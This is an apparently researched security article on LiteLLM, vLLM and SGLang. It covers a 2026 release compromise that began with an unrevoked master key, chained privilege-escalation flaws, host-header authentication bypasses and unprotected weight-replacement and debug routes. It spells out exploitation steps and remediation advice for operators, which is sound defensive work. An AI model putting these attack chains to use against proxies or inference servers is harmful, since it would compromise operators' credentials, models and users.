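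Malicious software can also copy keys. In March 2026, attackers published infected LiteLLM packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. The security company CloudSEK warned in ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* that removing the package does not invalidate credentials the attackers have already copied.

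Administrators can revoke a LiteLLM client key by finding it in the dashboard and deleting or blocking it, according to *LiteLLM API Key*, a page about GitGuardian's tool for finding leaked secrets. Replacing the master key takes more work because the proxy reads it at startup, so the operator has to set a new value and restart every copy of the proxy. This work, and the interruption to any script that still uses the old key, may tempt a team to delay the change. GitGuardian's tool can also check whether a key it has found is still valid. A check like this is worth repeating after the clean-up because a refusal from the server is direct evidence that the key was revoked.

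### The October 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

BerriAI's own staff confused the two steps, or at least completed only one of them. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) is the company's account of what followed, written by Jensen, its director of security, and Wang, one of its engineers.

On 27 May 2026, someone committed a configuration file to a public repository for one of the company's experimental projects. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which the company used to coordinate coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, force-pushed over the commit and identified the exposed keys that needed to be revoked. But according to the analysis, "key revocation did not occur for the master key." The analysis, published almost five months later, links to the file in the original commit.

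The Agent Platform proposed changes to code on GitHub, so it needed a GitHub token. Its token came from GitHub's command-line program and belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, which gave them an owner's access to every repository. A cautious set-up would have used a service account, which is for a program rather than a person, with access to only a few repositories.

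Two-factor authentication did not stop them. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but it does not apply this check to tokens from the command-line program, which are issued after the two-factor login.

The attacker then collected more credentials by adding commits to branches of internal repositories. These commits started automated build jobs that sent out whatever secrets the jobs could read, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and looked there mainly for keys to model providers.

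With several identities, the attacker could make a change under one name and approve it under another. They first tried to alter the repository that controls releases so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from their own repository. The approval rules there were strict, and the attempt failed. They then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and pushed the change directly, which was more likely to be noticed.

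Normally, an engineer had to start a release and a special account had to approve it. That account worked only on a physical device in the company's office. Earlier the same week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up a run of bug fixes, and let any two engineers start and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. The company's release system then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with the attacker's code in it.

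Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package was available from PyPI, Python's public package library, for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The infected container images stayed up for 154 minutes, until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people with access to the image registry. These images also carried general labels such as "latest", so a system that automatically fetched the newest version would have received one without anyone choosing 1.107.0.

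The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program there used LiteLLM. It searched for cloud credentials, logins saved in browsers, and the files where coding agents store their keys. On machines that ran the proxy, it also tried to copy the provider credentials from the database.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads and writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. The number of victims could be well below the number of downloads, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. It could also be higher, because a single infected build machine may hold credentials for many projects.

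#### The superseded explanation

The first reports gave a different cause. On 22 October, Help Net Security reported that the company believed the attacker had broken into an internal LiteLLM deployment, probably through a recently patched flaw, and found the GitHub tokens in its logs. The company had seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, and a proxy that logs responses would store that token.

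Jensen and Wang replaced this explanation the next day and describe some of the earlier statements as inaccurate or incomplete. In their account, the owner's token came from the Agent Platform and the attacker got in with the leaked master key. Tokens in response logs may still be a hazard for organisations that use coding agents through a proxy. But a team that followed only the first reports might have installed updates and cleaned its logs, which would not have revoked an old key.

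The later account also comes from the company, and outside reports mostly repeat it. It is fairly convincing, partly because a key that staff had already marked for revocation is more embarrassing for the company than the earlier explanation of an unknown intruder exploiting a software flaw.

### What would have broken the chain

The master key was public on 27 May, and the attacker used it 136 days later, on 10 October. The malicious release followed after another 11 days, 147 days after the key was exposed. The attacker may have copied the key within minutes of the commit or found it much later. Either way, revoking the key at any time during those 136 days would have prevented this particular entry, and staff had known from the start that it needed to be revoked.

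Other controls could have interrupted the attack further along.

| Control | What it would have prevented | What the attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the master key after the commit | Entry to the Agent Platform with the leaked key | Looked for another way in |
| Allowing connections to the platform only from the staff network | Use of the key from outside | Used the key after compromising a machine on that network |
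| Giving the platform a narrow token from a service account | An owner's access to all repositories | Changed code in the repositories the token covered |
| Keeping secrets away from build jobs on unreviewed branches | Theft of the two engineers' tokens by this method | Published a release with the owner's token |
| Keeping the device-bound approval for releases | Approval with an engineer's stolen token | Removed the rule with the owner's token |

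Revocation is the best single measure. It acts earliest, requires only one restart and does not depend on how the company's other systems are connected. A narrow GitHub token is nearly as good, and it protects against every way into the platform, including undiscovered flaws. But it might not have stopped the attack. The attacker stole the engineers' tokens by adding branches, which the platform also needed to do to propose changes. If the narrow token had covered a repository whose build jobs could read the engineers' tokens, the attacker might still have stolen them.

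The company's decision to relax the approval rule days before the release probably mattered less than its timing suggests. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway, and believe that the attacker used separate engineers' tokens to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the audit log. Keeping the device-bound approval might have given the company an earlier warning, but only if someone was watching for changes to the rules.

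Once the file was public, staff found the mistake quickly, so better scanning for secrets would not have helped at that stage. They lacked a way to notice that the old master key had not been disabled. Trying the key a day later would have revealed this, because the platform would still have accepted it. A ticket that stays open until the server rejects the old key provides the same check without special software.

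Since the attack, BerriAI has begun revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services. The company used to sign its releases with a stored key so that users could verify that a file came from the publisher. According to LiteLLM, it has used keyless signing since version 1.111.0-dev.3. With this method, the release system proves its identity each time and receives a short-lived certificate, which removes one more secret that someone could steal or forget to revoke. Keyless signing would probably not have exposed version 1.107.0 as a forgery, because the company's real release system produced that version and would have signed it by either method.

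On 30 October the company published another post about its changes and tried to explain why its security work after the March compromise had not prevented this one. That work had included a new release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. The October attacker had obtained a token from an experimental tool outside that process and could use it to change the process itself.

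## How a client key gains administrative rights

An attacker can gain administrative rights on a LiteLLM proxy without learning its master key. If the proxy's authentication or authorisation is faulty, someone with an ordinary client key, or no key at all, may get into the management interface.

The table below sorts eight faults that researchers found in LiteLLM by the check that failed. Authorisation faults let a correctly identified caller do too much, while authentication faults let in a caller the proxy should have rejected.

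| Failed check | Fault | Needed beforehand | What the caller could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Settings route (CVE-2026-35029) | Any valid key | Change the proxy's configuration | 1.83.0 |
| Authorisation | Routes chosen by the key's owner (CVE-2026-47101) | An ordinary user's key | Reach administrators' routes | 1.83.14 |
| Authorisation | Users editing their own role (CVE-2026-47102) | An organisation administrator's key, or an ordinary key and the fault above | Become a proxy administrator | 1.83.10 |
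| Authorisation | Tool-test routes (CVE-2026-42271) | Any valid key | Run commands on the proxy's machine | 1.83.7 |
| Authentication | Database lookup of the key (CVE-2026-42208) | A connection to the proxy | Read the database and perhaps change it | 1.83.7 |
| Authentication | Misleading host header (CVE-2026-48710) | A connection to the proxy | Reach management routes | 1.84.0 |
| Authentication | Tool sessions (CVE-2026-59822) | A connection to the proxy | Use the tools connected to the proxy | 1.84.0 |
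| Authentication | Setting for database failures | A connection, a non-default setting and a failing database | Act as a proxy administrator | A release after 1.82.3 |

### Routes that accepted any valid key

LiteLLM's dashboard saves changes to the proxy's settings through one route that only administrators should be able to use, but the function behind it did not check the caller's role. According to *GHSA-53MR-6C8Q-9789* (2026), the GCVE vulnerability database's copy of the maintainers' advisory, this let a caller change environment variables, make the proxy load Python code of their choosing, read files on the server, or replace the dashboard's username and password.

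LiteLLM credits the security company Lakera with finding the fault, which a researcher at SEC Consult also found. In *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, Müller describes exploiting it from an ordinary account. He added a rule that forwarded requests to his own server, and the proxy attached its database connection string to those requests.

BerriAI restricted the route to administrators in version 1.83.0. No LiteLLM setting fixes the vulnerability in earlier versions, and the advisory's only interim measure is to limit who receives keys. Operators can also block requests to the route before they reach the proxy, as Zenity Labs recommends.

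The routes for testing MCP tool servers, which let an administrator preview a server before saving it, had the same gap. According to GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026), the route for saving a server already required the administrator role. Previewing a server carried the same risk as saving one, so the test routes needed to require that role too.

The fault affected versions from 1.74.2 until BerriAI added the role check in 1.83.7. Operators who cannot upgrade can block both test routes at a reverse proxy, which disables only the preview.

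### Keys and users that set their own permissions

Obsidian Security explains that LiteLLM controls access to management routes in two stages. A route gate first checks the requested route against a list for the caller's role. The function behind the route must then check what the caller may do there, such as which records and fields they may change.

A key can also have its own list of permitted routes, meant to restrict what the key can do. One check in LiteLLM refused any route missing from this list, as intended. But the route gate also let a request through if the key's list included the route, even when the caller's role did not permit it. The list could therefore give a key more access than the caller's role allowed.

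Ordinary users can create keys for themselves, and LiteLLM checked only that the new key would belong to the caller. It then stored whatever routes the caller had requested for the key, including administrators' routes. This flaw, CVE-2026-47101, let users give their keys rights they did not have themselves.

BerriAI first stopped non-administrators from setting the list when they created or updated a key. The routes for replacing a key and creating a service-account key had the same gap, so the complete fix took three sets of changes. *CVE-2026-47101* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 1.83.14 as affected.

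CVE-2026-47102 affected the second stage. LiteLLM let users update only their own records but failed to restrict which fields they could change. A user who could reach the update route could therefore change their own role to proxy administrator.

According to STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch*, an account of a security team's work on LiteLLM, the route for creating users already allowed only a proxy administrator to create an administrative user. The developers had not applied the same check to the update route.

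Ordinary users could not normally get through the route gate to update their role, but organisation administrators could. They needed no other flaw, according to the official CVE record, MITRE's *LiteLLM < 1.83.10 Privilege Escalation via User Update* (2026). An administrator trusted with one department could therefore take over the whole proxy. Version 1.83.10 fixes this. For older versions, Red Hat recommends in the same record limiting both the single and bulk update routes to trusted administrators and checking for unexpected promotions.

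### From an ordinary account to running code

Obsidian Security combined these faults into an attack chain that starts with LiteLLM's default role for regular users. The attacker might be an employee or someone who stole an employee's key.

The attacker first creates a key whose list of allowed routes includes administrators' routes. The key still belongs to an ordinary user, but it passes the route check. The attacker then needs a management function that does not separately check the user's role.

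Before LiteLLM version 1.82.0, an attacker with an ordinary account could run programs on the server just by registering a guardrail, without becoming an administrator. This appears to be the same fault, CVE-2026-59821, that strangers could exploit on proxies without a master key. The registration function relied on the route gate to admit only administrators. LiteLLM's developers meant to limit the guardrail's code to a small set of safe functions, but they didn't withhold Python's built-in functions, which Python adds to such code by default.

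The separate route for testing guardrails had a filter that rejected code containing certain words. The security company X41 D-Sec got past the filter without using any of those words, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-40217. BerriAI eventually replaced the filter with RestrictedPython, a library that limits what Python code can do.

In February 2026, BerriAI added an explicit role check to the guardrail functions, so a key with extra routes was no longer enough to use them. This closed the direct path about two months before the company fixed the route list. Attackers could still run code indirectly by using the extended key to reach the user-update route, promoting their own account, and then using features meant for administrators, such as local tool servers.

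The attacker never needs the master key. The researchers trace the chain to code that repeatedly assumed an earlier check had already verified the caller. They recommend that each function check that the caller may perform its action, even behind a route gate. The February patch supports this advice, since a role check in the right function blocked an attack while the gate was still faulty.

The route-list and role-editing faults each score 8.8 on version 3 of the CVSS scale, while the researchers rate the whole chain 9.9 out of 10. A team that ranks flaws one at a time could reasonably rank both faults below a flaw scored 9.5, even though together they can give an ordinary user control of the server.

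### New paths after each patch

After the fix for Obsidian's chain, an attacker with a client key could still reach the management interface. STAR Labs was preparing for Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with LiteLLM among its targets. The organisers confirmed that contestants would start with an ordinary user's key. The team built a working attack on LiteLLM 1.83.7, lost it to a patch, and then did the same with 1.83.10.

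The attack on LiteLLM 1.83.7 relied on users being able to edit their own role. It reached the update route through a second list of routes on the key, because LiteLLM did not check every form in which users could submit that list. In 1.83.10, BerriAI fixed the role fault but not the incomplete check on the list.

On LiteLLM 1.83.10, the researchers used the same list to reach the routes for teams and invitations. LiteLLM let team administrators invite any member of their team without checking whether that member had a higher role. The researchers created a team, added the proxy's main administrator to it and generated an invitation in that administrator's name. The route for accepting invitations required no key and returned the administrator's credentials. BerriAI then added a check on the session of the person accepting an invitation.

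By 1.83.14, the team no longer had a way to become an administrator, so it looked for the master key itself. LiteLLM lets operators enter the name of an environment variable in place of a secret, and the proxy fills in the value later. Ordinary users could save such a reference in their own key's logging settings and choose which server received the logs. A user who named the variable holding the master key could make the proxy send the master key to that server.

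BerriAI had blocked these references in live requests about two weeks earlier, but not in the route that stored them for later use. The next fix rejected references when a user tried to save them. The contest build, 1.83.14-stable.patch.3, did not include that fix, and STAR Labs later got the master key from it as well. The team never competed, because its LiteLLM entry was not registered.

These attacks are good evidence that the boundary between users and administrators was weak in more places than the CVE list suggests. They are less useful for judging a typical company's risk, because a contest team can work on one product for weeks, and an attacker without a key would have had to exploit another flaw first.

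### Faults in checking the key

The authentication faults are generally more urgent on a public proxy because a stranger can exploit them. CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the code LiteLLM uses to look up keys. A caller could send a specially written value in place of a key, and under some conditions LiteLLM passed part of it to the database as a command. A program should treat anything a caller sends as data, particularly before it knows who the caller is.

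According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package*, an attacker could read the proxy's database and possibly modify it. LiteLLM notes that the damage also depends on the database account's permissions. The fault affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Operators who exposed an affected proxy to untrusted networks can check their PostgreSQL query history for signs of an attack, using a query LiteLLM published.

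The vulnerable code runs only after the proxy has handled some legitimate traffic, according to runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities*. A security team that tests a fresh install could therefore wrongly conclude that its production proxy is safe.

LiteLLM 1.83.0 fixed a narrower authentication fault, CVE-2026-35030. It affected only proxies that accept JWTs (signed login tokens), which is off by default. The proxy cached each user's details under the first 20 characters of their token. Those characters describe how the token is signed, so they are the same for many users. An attacker could forge a token that matched another user's cache entry and take over that user's session. LiteLLM now uses a hash of the whole token as the cache key.

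The same release fixed a password fault that involved both checks. Several routes returned users' password hashes to anyone with a valid key, which was an authorisation fault. The login route also accepted a hash in place of the password, so a user who obtained an administrator's hash could sign in as that administrator.

CVE-2026-59822 was a flaw in how LiteLLM authenticated sessions with MCP tools. Some tool servers handle their own logins through OAuth 2.0, and LiteLLM passes the caller's token on to them. When a token failed LiteLLM's own check, the proxy could treat it as one meant for a tool server and continue with an empty identity. A caller with a made-up token could then list the proxy's tools and use the services connected to them (GitLab, *CVE-2026-59822*, 2026).

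That access is not administrative in LiteLLM's sense, because it does not let the caller create keys or change users, but it may be just as harmful if one of the tools can edit a customer database. CyberExperts reports that version 1.84.0 passes tokens on only when the target server is set up for OAuth, and refuses the request if the proxy cannot identify the server. CISA added the vulnerability to its KEV catalogue on 2 September 2026.

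### A host header that misleads the route check

An HTTP request contains the path the caller wants and a Host header with the server's name. Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM's proxy is built on, joined the two to reconstruct the full address without checking that the header contained only characters allowed in a host name. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* explains that a caller could therefore put text in the header that Starlette would read as part of the path.

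Starlette used the real path to choose which function to run, but LiteLLM's key check used the path from the reconstructed address. With a malformed header, the reconstructed path could match a public route that needs no key while the server ran a management function. Such a check is reliable only if it uses the same route that the server will run.

LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* gives three conditions for the attack: the operator runs the proxy server, not only LiteLLM's Python library; the version is earlier than 1.84.0; and untrusted clients can reach the proxy. From 1.84.0, the key check takes the path directly from the request instead of from a reconstructed address. BerriAI then searched the proxy for other code that relied on the reconstructed address and corrected it.

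X41 D-Sec recommends a reverse proxy that rejects invalid Host headers, such as nginx, but LiteLLM's maintainers warn that nginx may not fully protect LiteLLM if it forwards the client's Host header unchanged. Because the protection depends on the configuration, operators should treat this filtering as a temporary measure and upgrade LiteLLM.

The flaw also has more than one CVE number. CVE-2026-48710 covers the fault in Starlette, while MITRE's *CVE-2026-49468* covers LiteLLM's use of the unreliable path. LiteLLM's post links only to the Starlette number, so someone searching for one number may miss advice filed under the other.

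vLLM's CVE-2026-48746 has the same cause. The server's key check also took the path from Starlette's reconstructed address. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50144* explains that a caller could bypass the check on routes beginning with /v1, which include the one for chat requests. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48746* lists versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 as affected, and links to X41 D-Sec's Starlette advisory.

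On LiteLLM, the caller could reach management functions, whereas on vLLM they could use the model without the key. This uses the operator's computing time but does not make anyone an administrator, because vLLM's key has no roles. A company that runs both programs has to update both, since updating LiteLLM does not change vLLM's code.

### Failing open when the database is down

If the database fails, LiteLLM by default rejects client keys that are not in its cache, which interrupts applications. An optional setting lets callers in without checking instead. LiteLLM warns operators to use this setting only where the public internet cannot reach the proxy.

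The LiteLLM code change that introduced this behaviour, *Allow failed DB connection requests to allow virtual keys*, gave unchecked callers the proxy administrator's user ID, which opened the management routes to them as well as allowing unpaid model requests. An identity limited to model requests could have kept applications running without opening those routes.

STAR Labs showed that attackers could make the proxy's database lookups fail. Version 1.82.3 looked up every unrecognized key in the database and did not cache rejected keys. It had ten database connections by default and no limit on how many keys a caller could try. A flood of invented keys could therefore use up the connections and cause lookups to fail, which the proxy treated as a database outage.

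The attack had to happen while the database was too busy to check a key but still able to save a new one. The team sent many requests to create a key and got one with administrative rights. An attacker could presumably keep using such a key after the database recovered.

The contest's organisers did not allow the setting, so the team could not have used this attack there. STAR Labs reports that BerriAI has fixed all the faults it found in 1.82.3, but does not say which release fixed this one. Operators can remove the risk on any version by leaving the setting off. Those who need the proxy to keep working when its database fails would do better to run a standby database.

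### When one fault supplies the missing key

When an advisory lists a valid key as a requirement for an attack, that requirement applies to the flaw on its own. If the same proxy also has an authentication flaw, the attacker may not need the key.

Horizon3.ai combined the tool-test flaw with BadHost, the host-header flaw in Starlette. *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* describes how a misleading header got the company's researchers past the key check, and the test routes had no role check to stop them. The combination affected proxies with LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 and Starlette 1.0.0 or earlier. Horizon3.ai rates it 10.0.

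The KEV entry for the Starlette flaw also mentions this combination, according to stack.watch's *Host Header Validation Bypass in Starlette <1.0.1 Leading to Routing Bypass*. The settings route probably had the same weakness before 1.83.0, because its function did not check roles either, but Horizon3.ai's account covers only the test routes.

runZero describes another combination, in which the database lookup fault opens the way to CVE-2026-42203 and the attacker ends up running code on the server. In its attack on 1.82.3, STAR Labs used the database setting to become an administrator and then exploited a fault in prompt templates that required that role. In each case, the first fault gave the attacker the access that the second one required.

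How urgently a team needed to fix the settings fault depended on the proxy's other weaknesses. LiteLLM correctly told users that strangers could not exploit that fault by itself, so a company might reasonably have put off the update if only a few trusted employees had keys. Delaying would have been unsafe on a proxy that also had the host-header fault, and even more so on one with no master key, where every caller was already an administrator.

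Fixing either fault can stop an attack that needs both. LiteLLM 1.83.7 did not fix the authentication fault, its use of the reconstructed path, but it restricted the test routes to administrators. A caller who bypassed the key check without an identity would then fail the role check. Other management functions might still lack a role check, so operators should fix the authentication fault too.

### Which release to install

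Published sources give conflicting version numbers for some of these fixes. For the settings route, SEC Consult lists versions up to and including 1.83.0 as vulnerable, but names 1.83.0-nightly, an early test build released before the stable version, as the fix. The maintainers' advisory lists 1.83.0 as the first fixed version, which is consistent with the fix appearing in the nightly build first.

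Sources also disagree about which older versions had the settings fault. Zenity Labs found that 1.81.0 already blocked its attack, while Müller succeeded against the later 1.81.12. Zenity used a read-only account and Müller an ordinary one, so LiteLLM may have blocked read-only accounts but not ordinary ones. The fault may also have returned between the two versions. It is safest to follow the advisory and treat every version before 1.83.0 as vulnerable.

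The advisory text copied by DepScope lists 1.83.11 as the version that fixed the guardrail filter, but links to the release of 1.83.10-stable. Obsidian Security confirms that 1.83.10-stable contained the replacement. The discrepancy does not affect anyone who installs 1.83.14, the first release with complete fixes for Obsidian's chain.

Fixed versions are harder to identify for the host-header fault because BerriAI also added its later fixes to older release series. LiteLLM lists 1.83.10-stable.patch.3 as having these fixes, but not 1.83.14, so a scanner that assumes a higher version number includes every earlier fix would wrongly treat 1.83.14 as fixed. Horizon3.ai recommends LiteLLM 1.83.7 with Starlette 1.0.1, which blocks the attack chain it tested but does not fix the route-list and role-editing faults.

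According to the advisories, 1.84.0 is the first release in the main series to fix all seven numbered faults in the table. LiteLLM recommends the latest release, which also has the host-header corrections first included in 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2. The exception to this recommendation is 1.107.0, a malicious version that BerriAI has withdrawn.

In *17 posts tagged with "security"*, LiteLLM announces that it will distribute fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. This gives organisations time to update before attackers can study the patch. Operators who rely only on public releases would remain vulnerable in the meantime, with no advisory to warn them.

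Upgrading does not reverse changes an attacker has already made. A user who promoted their own account stays an administrator until someone corrects the role, and a key created through one of these faults may still work. After upgrading, operators should review roles and keys, including the routes each key permits, as they would after losing the master key.

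## Debug and control interfaces in inference servers

Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang have no user accounts or roles, so an intruder who reaches a control route with the right key can take control of the server. Some control routes require no key, even when the operator has set one for chat requests.

The table groups these routes by their effect on the server.

| Effect | Examples | Legitimate use | Harm if a stranger uses it |
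|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses state | Return startup settings, metrics or logged prompts | Diagnosing faults and planning capacity | Leaked credentials and prompts |
| Changes state | Pause generation, clear a cache, load or replace weights | Maintenance, scaling and reinforcement learning | An outage, or altered answers |
| Executes code | Call the engine's internal functions, or run a function that the client supplies | Development and custom text generation | Control of the machine |

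A fault can make a route more dangerous than its purpose suggests. In SGLang, a route for replacing a model's weights could also run an attacker's code, and two routes for copying weights between machines could send the model to a stranger.

### Disclosing settings and prompts

Someone investigating why a server keeps running out of memory needs to know how it was started. SGLang has a route that returns the server's launch arguments, token limits and memory pool sizes. vLLM has a similar route, but only in its development mode.

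Returning every startup argument is risky because some are secrets. SGLang's startup arguments can include the client key, the administrative key and the password for its TLS private key.

Performance metrics are less sensitive, but vLLM reports its load and version number to anyone who can connect, and an attacker can use the version to find published flaws to try. If SGLang runs with gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs, it starts a second server for metrics and profiling, by default on the port one above the main port. Operators may overlook this port, and a firewall rule that restricts only the main port leaves it open.

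Debugging tools can also save prompts. SGLang's request log is off by default, but once turned on, its standard setting records part of every prompt and answer. Another option saves recent requests, including those still in progress, when the server crashes. Developers need this record because a crash may depend on one unusual prompt. Operators should protect the folder that holds it as they would protect the prompts themselves.

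Clients may be able to learn about each other's prompts without any debug route. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM reuses its earlier calculations and starts responding sooner. A client can therefore guess how another client's prompt begins, send that guess, and time the response to see if it was right. In research cited by the vLLM project, this test was almost perfectly accurate for beginnings of only eight tokens. Operators who serve several customers can prevent it by adding a different secret value to each customer's requests, because vLLM then reuses calculations only between requests with the same value.

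#### Verbose errors in vLLM

Error messages can also disclose a server's internal state. vLLM used to return some errors that included memory addresses, which show where the program keeps its data. Its developers wrote a function to remove the addresses, but several parts of the server sent error messages without using it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-54236* lists the Anthropic-compatible routes, the code that streams answers and the live speech-recognition service among these parts. A stranger could trigger one of these errors with a malformed image. The developers completed the fix in version 0.23.1rc0.

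The flaw scores 5.3 out of 10, which seems reasonable. Operating systems place data at random addresses to hinder attacks that corrupt memory, and a leaked address weakens that defence. An attacker would still need a separate memory flaw to do any harm.

### Changing a running server

Reinforcement learning is the main reason inference servers have routes for replacing weights. During training, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The inference server generates the answers because it does so efficiently, but its copy of the model is out of date after each training step. Restarting the server every time to load the new weights would waste much of the hardware's time.

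SGLang describes how a training system can avoid these restarts. When training and generation share the same graphics processors (GPUs), a cycle works roughly like this:

1. The server finishes its current requests and releases the GPU memory that holds the model and its cached calculations. The server program keeps running.
2. The training software uses that memory to update the model.
3. The server takes the memory back and loads the new weights.
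4. By default, the server clears its cache, because the old calculations do not match the new weights.
5. Generation starts again.

The training software can deliver the weights in three ways. It can save them to disk, which is simplest and lets a newly added server load the same files. If training and generation share GPUs, it can pass the weights in memory, which is faster. If they run on separate machines, it can send the weights over a network connection between the GPUs.

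A training system may use these routes thousands of times, but a server that only answers chat requests rarely needs them. A stranger who can reach them can pause the service, cancel requests in progress, or slow the server by repeatedly clearing its cache.

A pause can be hard to notice because SGLang's health check for Amazon's SageMaker platform still reports success while generation is paused. SGLang's readiness check reports that the server is unavailable, so it is the one to monitor for unexpected pauses.

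Replacing the weights does more lasting harm because every application then receives answers from the attacker's model. SGLang accepts only weights with the same architecture and number of parameters as the current model. This check would hardly limit an attacker if the server runs a public model, since they can download a copy and retrain it. SGLang reports a version label for the weights, but the caller who replaces them supplies it, so an unchanged label does not prove that the weights are unchanged. After an intrusion, operators should restart the server from model files they have verified.

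Adapters raise a similar problem in vLLM. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, for example to make it answer in a company's style. vLLM can load adapters while it runs if the operator turns on two settings, both off by default. The routes for loading and removing them begin with /v1, so vLLM's key covers them, but applications use the same key for chat, so any application that holds it can load an adapter. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy or network rules to limit these routes to administrators.

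### Running code on the server

SGLang lets a client send, along with its request, a Python function that adjusts the probability of each possible next token. Developers can use this to ban certain words or try out a new output format without restarting the server.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) explains how this feature lets a client who can send an ordinary generation request run programs on the server. The client packs the function with dill, a Python library that stores objects as data, and unpacking that data can run any code it contains. SGLang turns the feature off by default, but its documentation recommended turning it on for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, two popular public models.

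The setting applies to the whole server, so an operator who wants to allow custom functions for an internal research team but not for public clients must run separate servers. SecureLayer7 proposes that operators install approved functions in advance and let clients choose one by name, which would keep the flexibility most applications need. It found no patch for the flaw in June 2026, so operators should leave the feature off unless they trust every client.

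CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, had published the custom-function flaw with two others in May. Its *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) lists SGLang's multimodal generation mode as a condition for all three. Antiproof, which found all three flaws, lists the same condition for the other two. But SecureLayer7 traces the custom-function flaw to the ordinary text-generation routes, so a server with custom functions enabled may be vulnerable even if it serves only text.

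vLLM can run code in other ways. In its development mode, a caller can invoke internal functions on the processes that run the model. vLLM also has an optional demonstration tool that lets a model write Python code and run it in a container. The container has no network isolation by default, so code from a manipulated model might reach other services inside the organisation. vLLM treats a cluster managed by Ray, a program for spreading work over several machines, as a single trusted group in which anyone who can submit work can run code.

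### vLLM and SGLang compared

The table compares the two servers' documented defaults and key checks. The entries for vLLM's routes date from October 2026 and those for SGLang's control routes from late November.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Default address and port | No address specified; port 8000 | Loopback only; port 30000 |
| Keys set by default | None | None |
| Separate administrative key | No | Yes |
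| What the client key covers | Paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere | Ordinary requests, but not administrators' routes |
| Replacing weights with only a client key set | Requires no key | Refused |
| Replacing weights with no key set | Requires no key | Refused |

Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* gives vLLM's default address only as "None", which does not tell an operator which network interfaces the server will use, so setting an address explicitly is safer. According to Mintlify's reference to vLLM's settings, the server can also listen on a Unix socket, a connection point in the machine's file system, instead of an address and port. A reverse proxy on the same machine can then reach vLLM, but other machines cannot connect to it directly.

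SGLang's loopback default is clearer, but many installations probably don't keep it. According to SecureLayer7, all of SGLang's official deployment examples made the server listen on every interface. The Docker Compose example also connected the container directly to the host's network, so the server was reachable on all the host's addresses.

#### What vLLM's key leaves open

vLLM's key covers more than the routes that imitate OpenAI's interface. It also covers routes compatible with Anthropic and Cohere, because their paths begin with one of the four protected prefixes. Before version 0.22.0, however, a misleading host header could get a caller past the check even on /v1 paths.

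Any vLLM server that generates text has control routes outside the prefixes that require an API key. A caller without a key can use them to pause generation, cancel requests, change the number of machines in use or update the model's weights. Another unprotected route, intended for SageMaker, gives access to the same models as the protected chat routes. An operator who sets a key and tests only the chat route will see the server reject requests without the key, and may wrongly conclude that every other route requires it too.

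vLLM's documentation for version 0.20.0 lists only /v1 as protected, and later versions added the other prefixes, so operators should check the documentation for their installed version. Plugins can also add routes. vLLM loads these plugins only if the operator names them, but a route they add outside the protected prefixes requires no key unless the plugin has its own check. A plugin can also replace one of vLLM's own routes without a warning.

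#### Development mode

Setting `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` to 1 turns on vLLM's development mode, which adds routes that return the detailed configuration, clear caches, put the engine to sleep and call its internal functions. None of these routes requires the API key. vLLM's developers call the internal-function route "extremely dangerous" and warn operators never to use the mode in production.

Teams that do reinforcement learning have a reason to turn on vLLM's development mode. They need the server to sleep while training uses the GPUs, and vLLM offers the sleep and wake commands over HTTP only in this mode. The mode also exposes a route that can call internal functions.

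vLLM's optional gRPC service is an alternative, since it can put the engine to sleep and start weight updates. It has no authentication or encryption, but it uses a port of its own, so a firewall can limit it to the training machines while applications use the HTTP port. The HTTP server's control routes would still need a reverse proxy in front of them. By default, the gRPC service is off. When it is on, it listens on the same address as the HTTP server, so an operator who opens HTTP to the network also opens gRPC unless the firewall blocks its port.

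#### Other ways to expose control routes

OpenVINO Model Server's key also covers only part of its interface. OpenVINO describes the key as an option for the generative routes, which begin with /v3.

SGLang-Omni, a related server for audio models, leaves its administrative routes open unless the operator sets a key. SGLang's *RL Admin Control* gives "backward compatibility" as the reason. Existing training scripts may call these routes without a key and would fail if the server began to require one. A new installation has no such scripts, so its operator should set the key from the start.

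Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running inference servers across many machines, is stricter. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo exposes only the SGLang engine functions that the operator lists at startup, and the list is empty by default. An operator who forgets about the feature therefore exposes nothing through it. A training team has to work out which functions it needs, but this is little work for a system that calls the same few functions repeatedly.

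### The six SGLang flaws of July 2026

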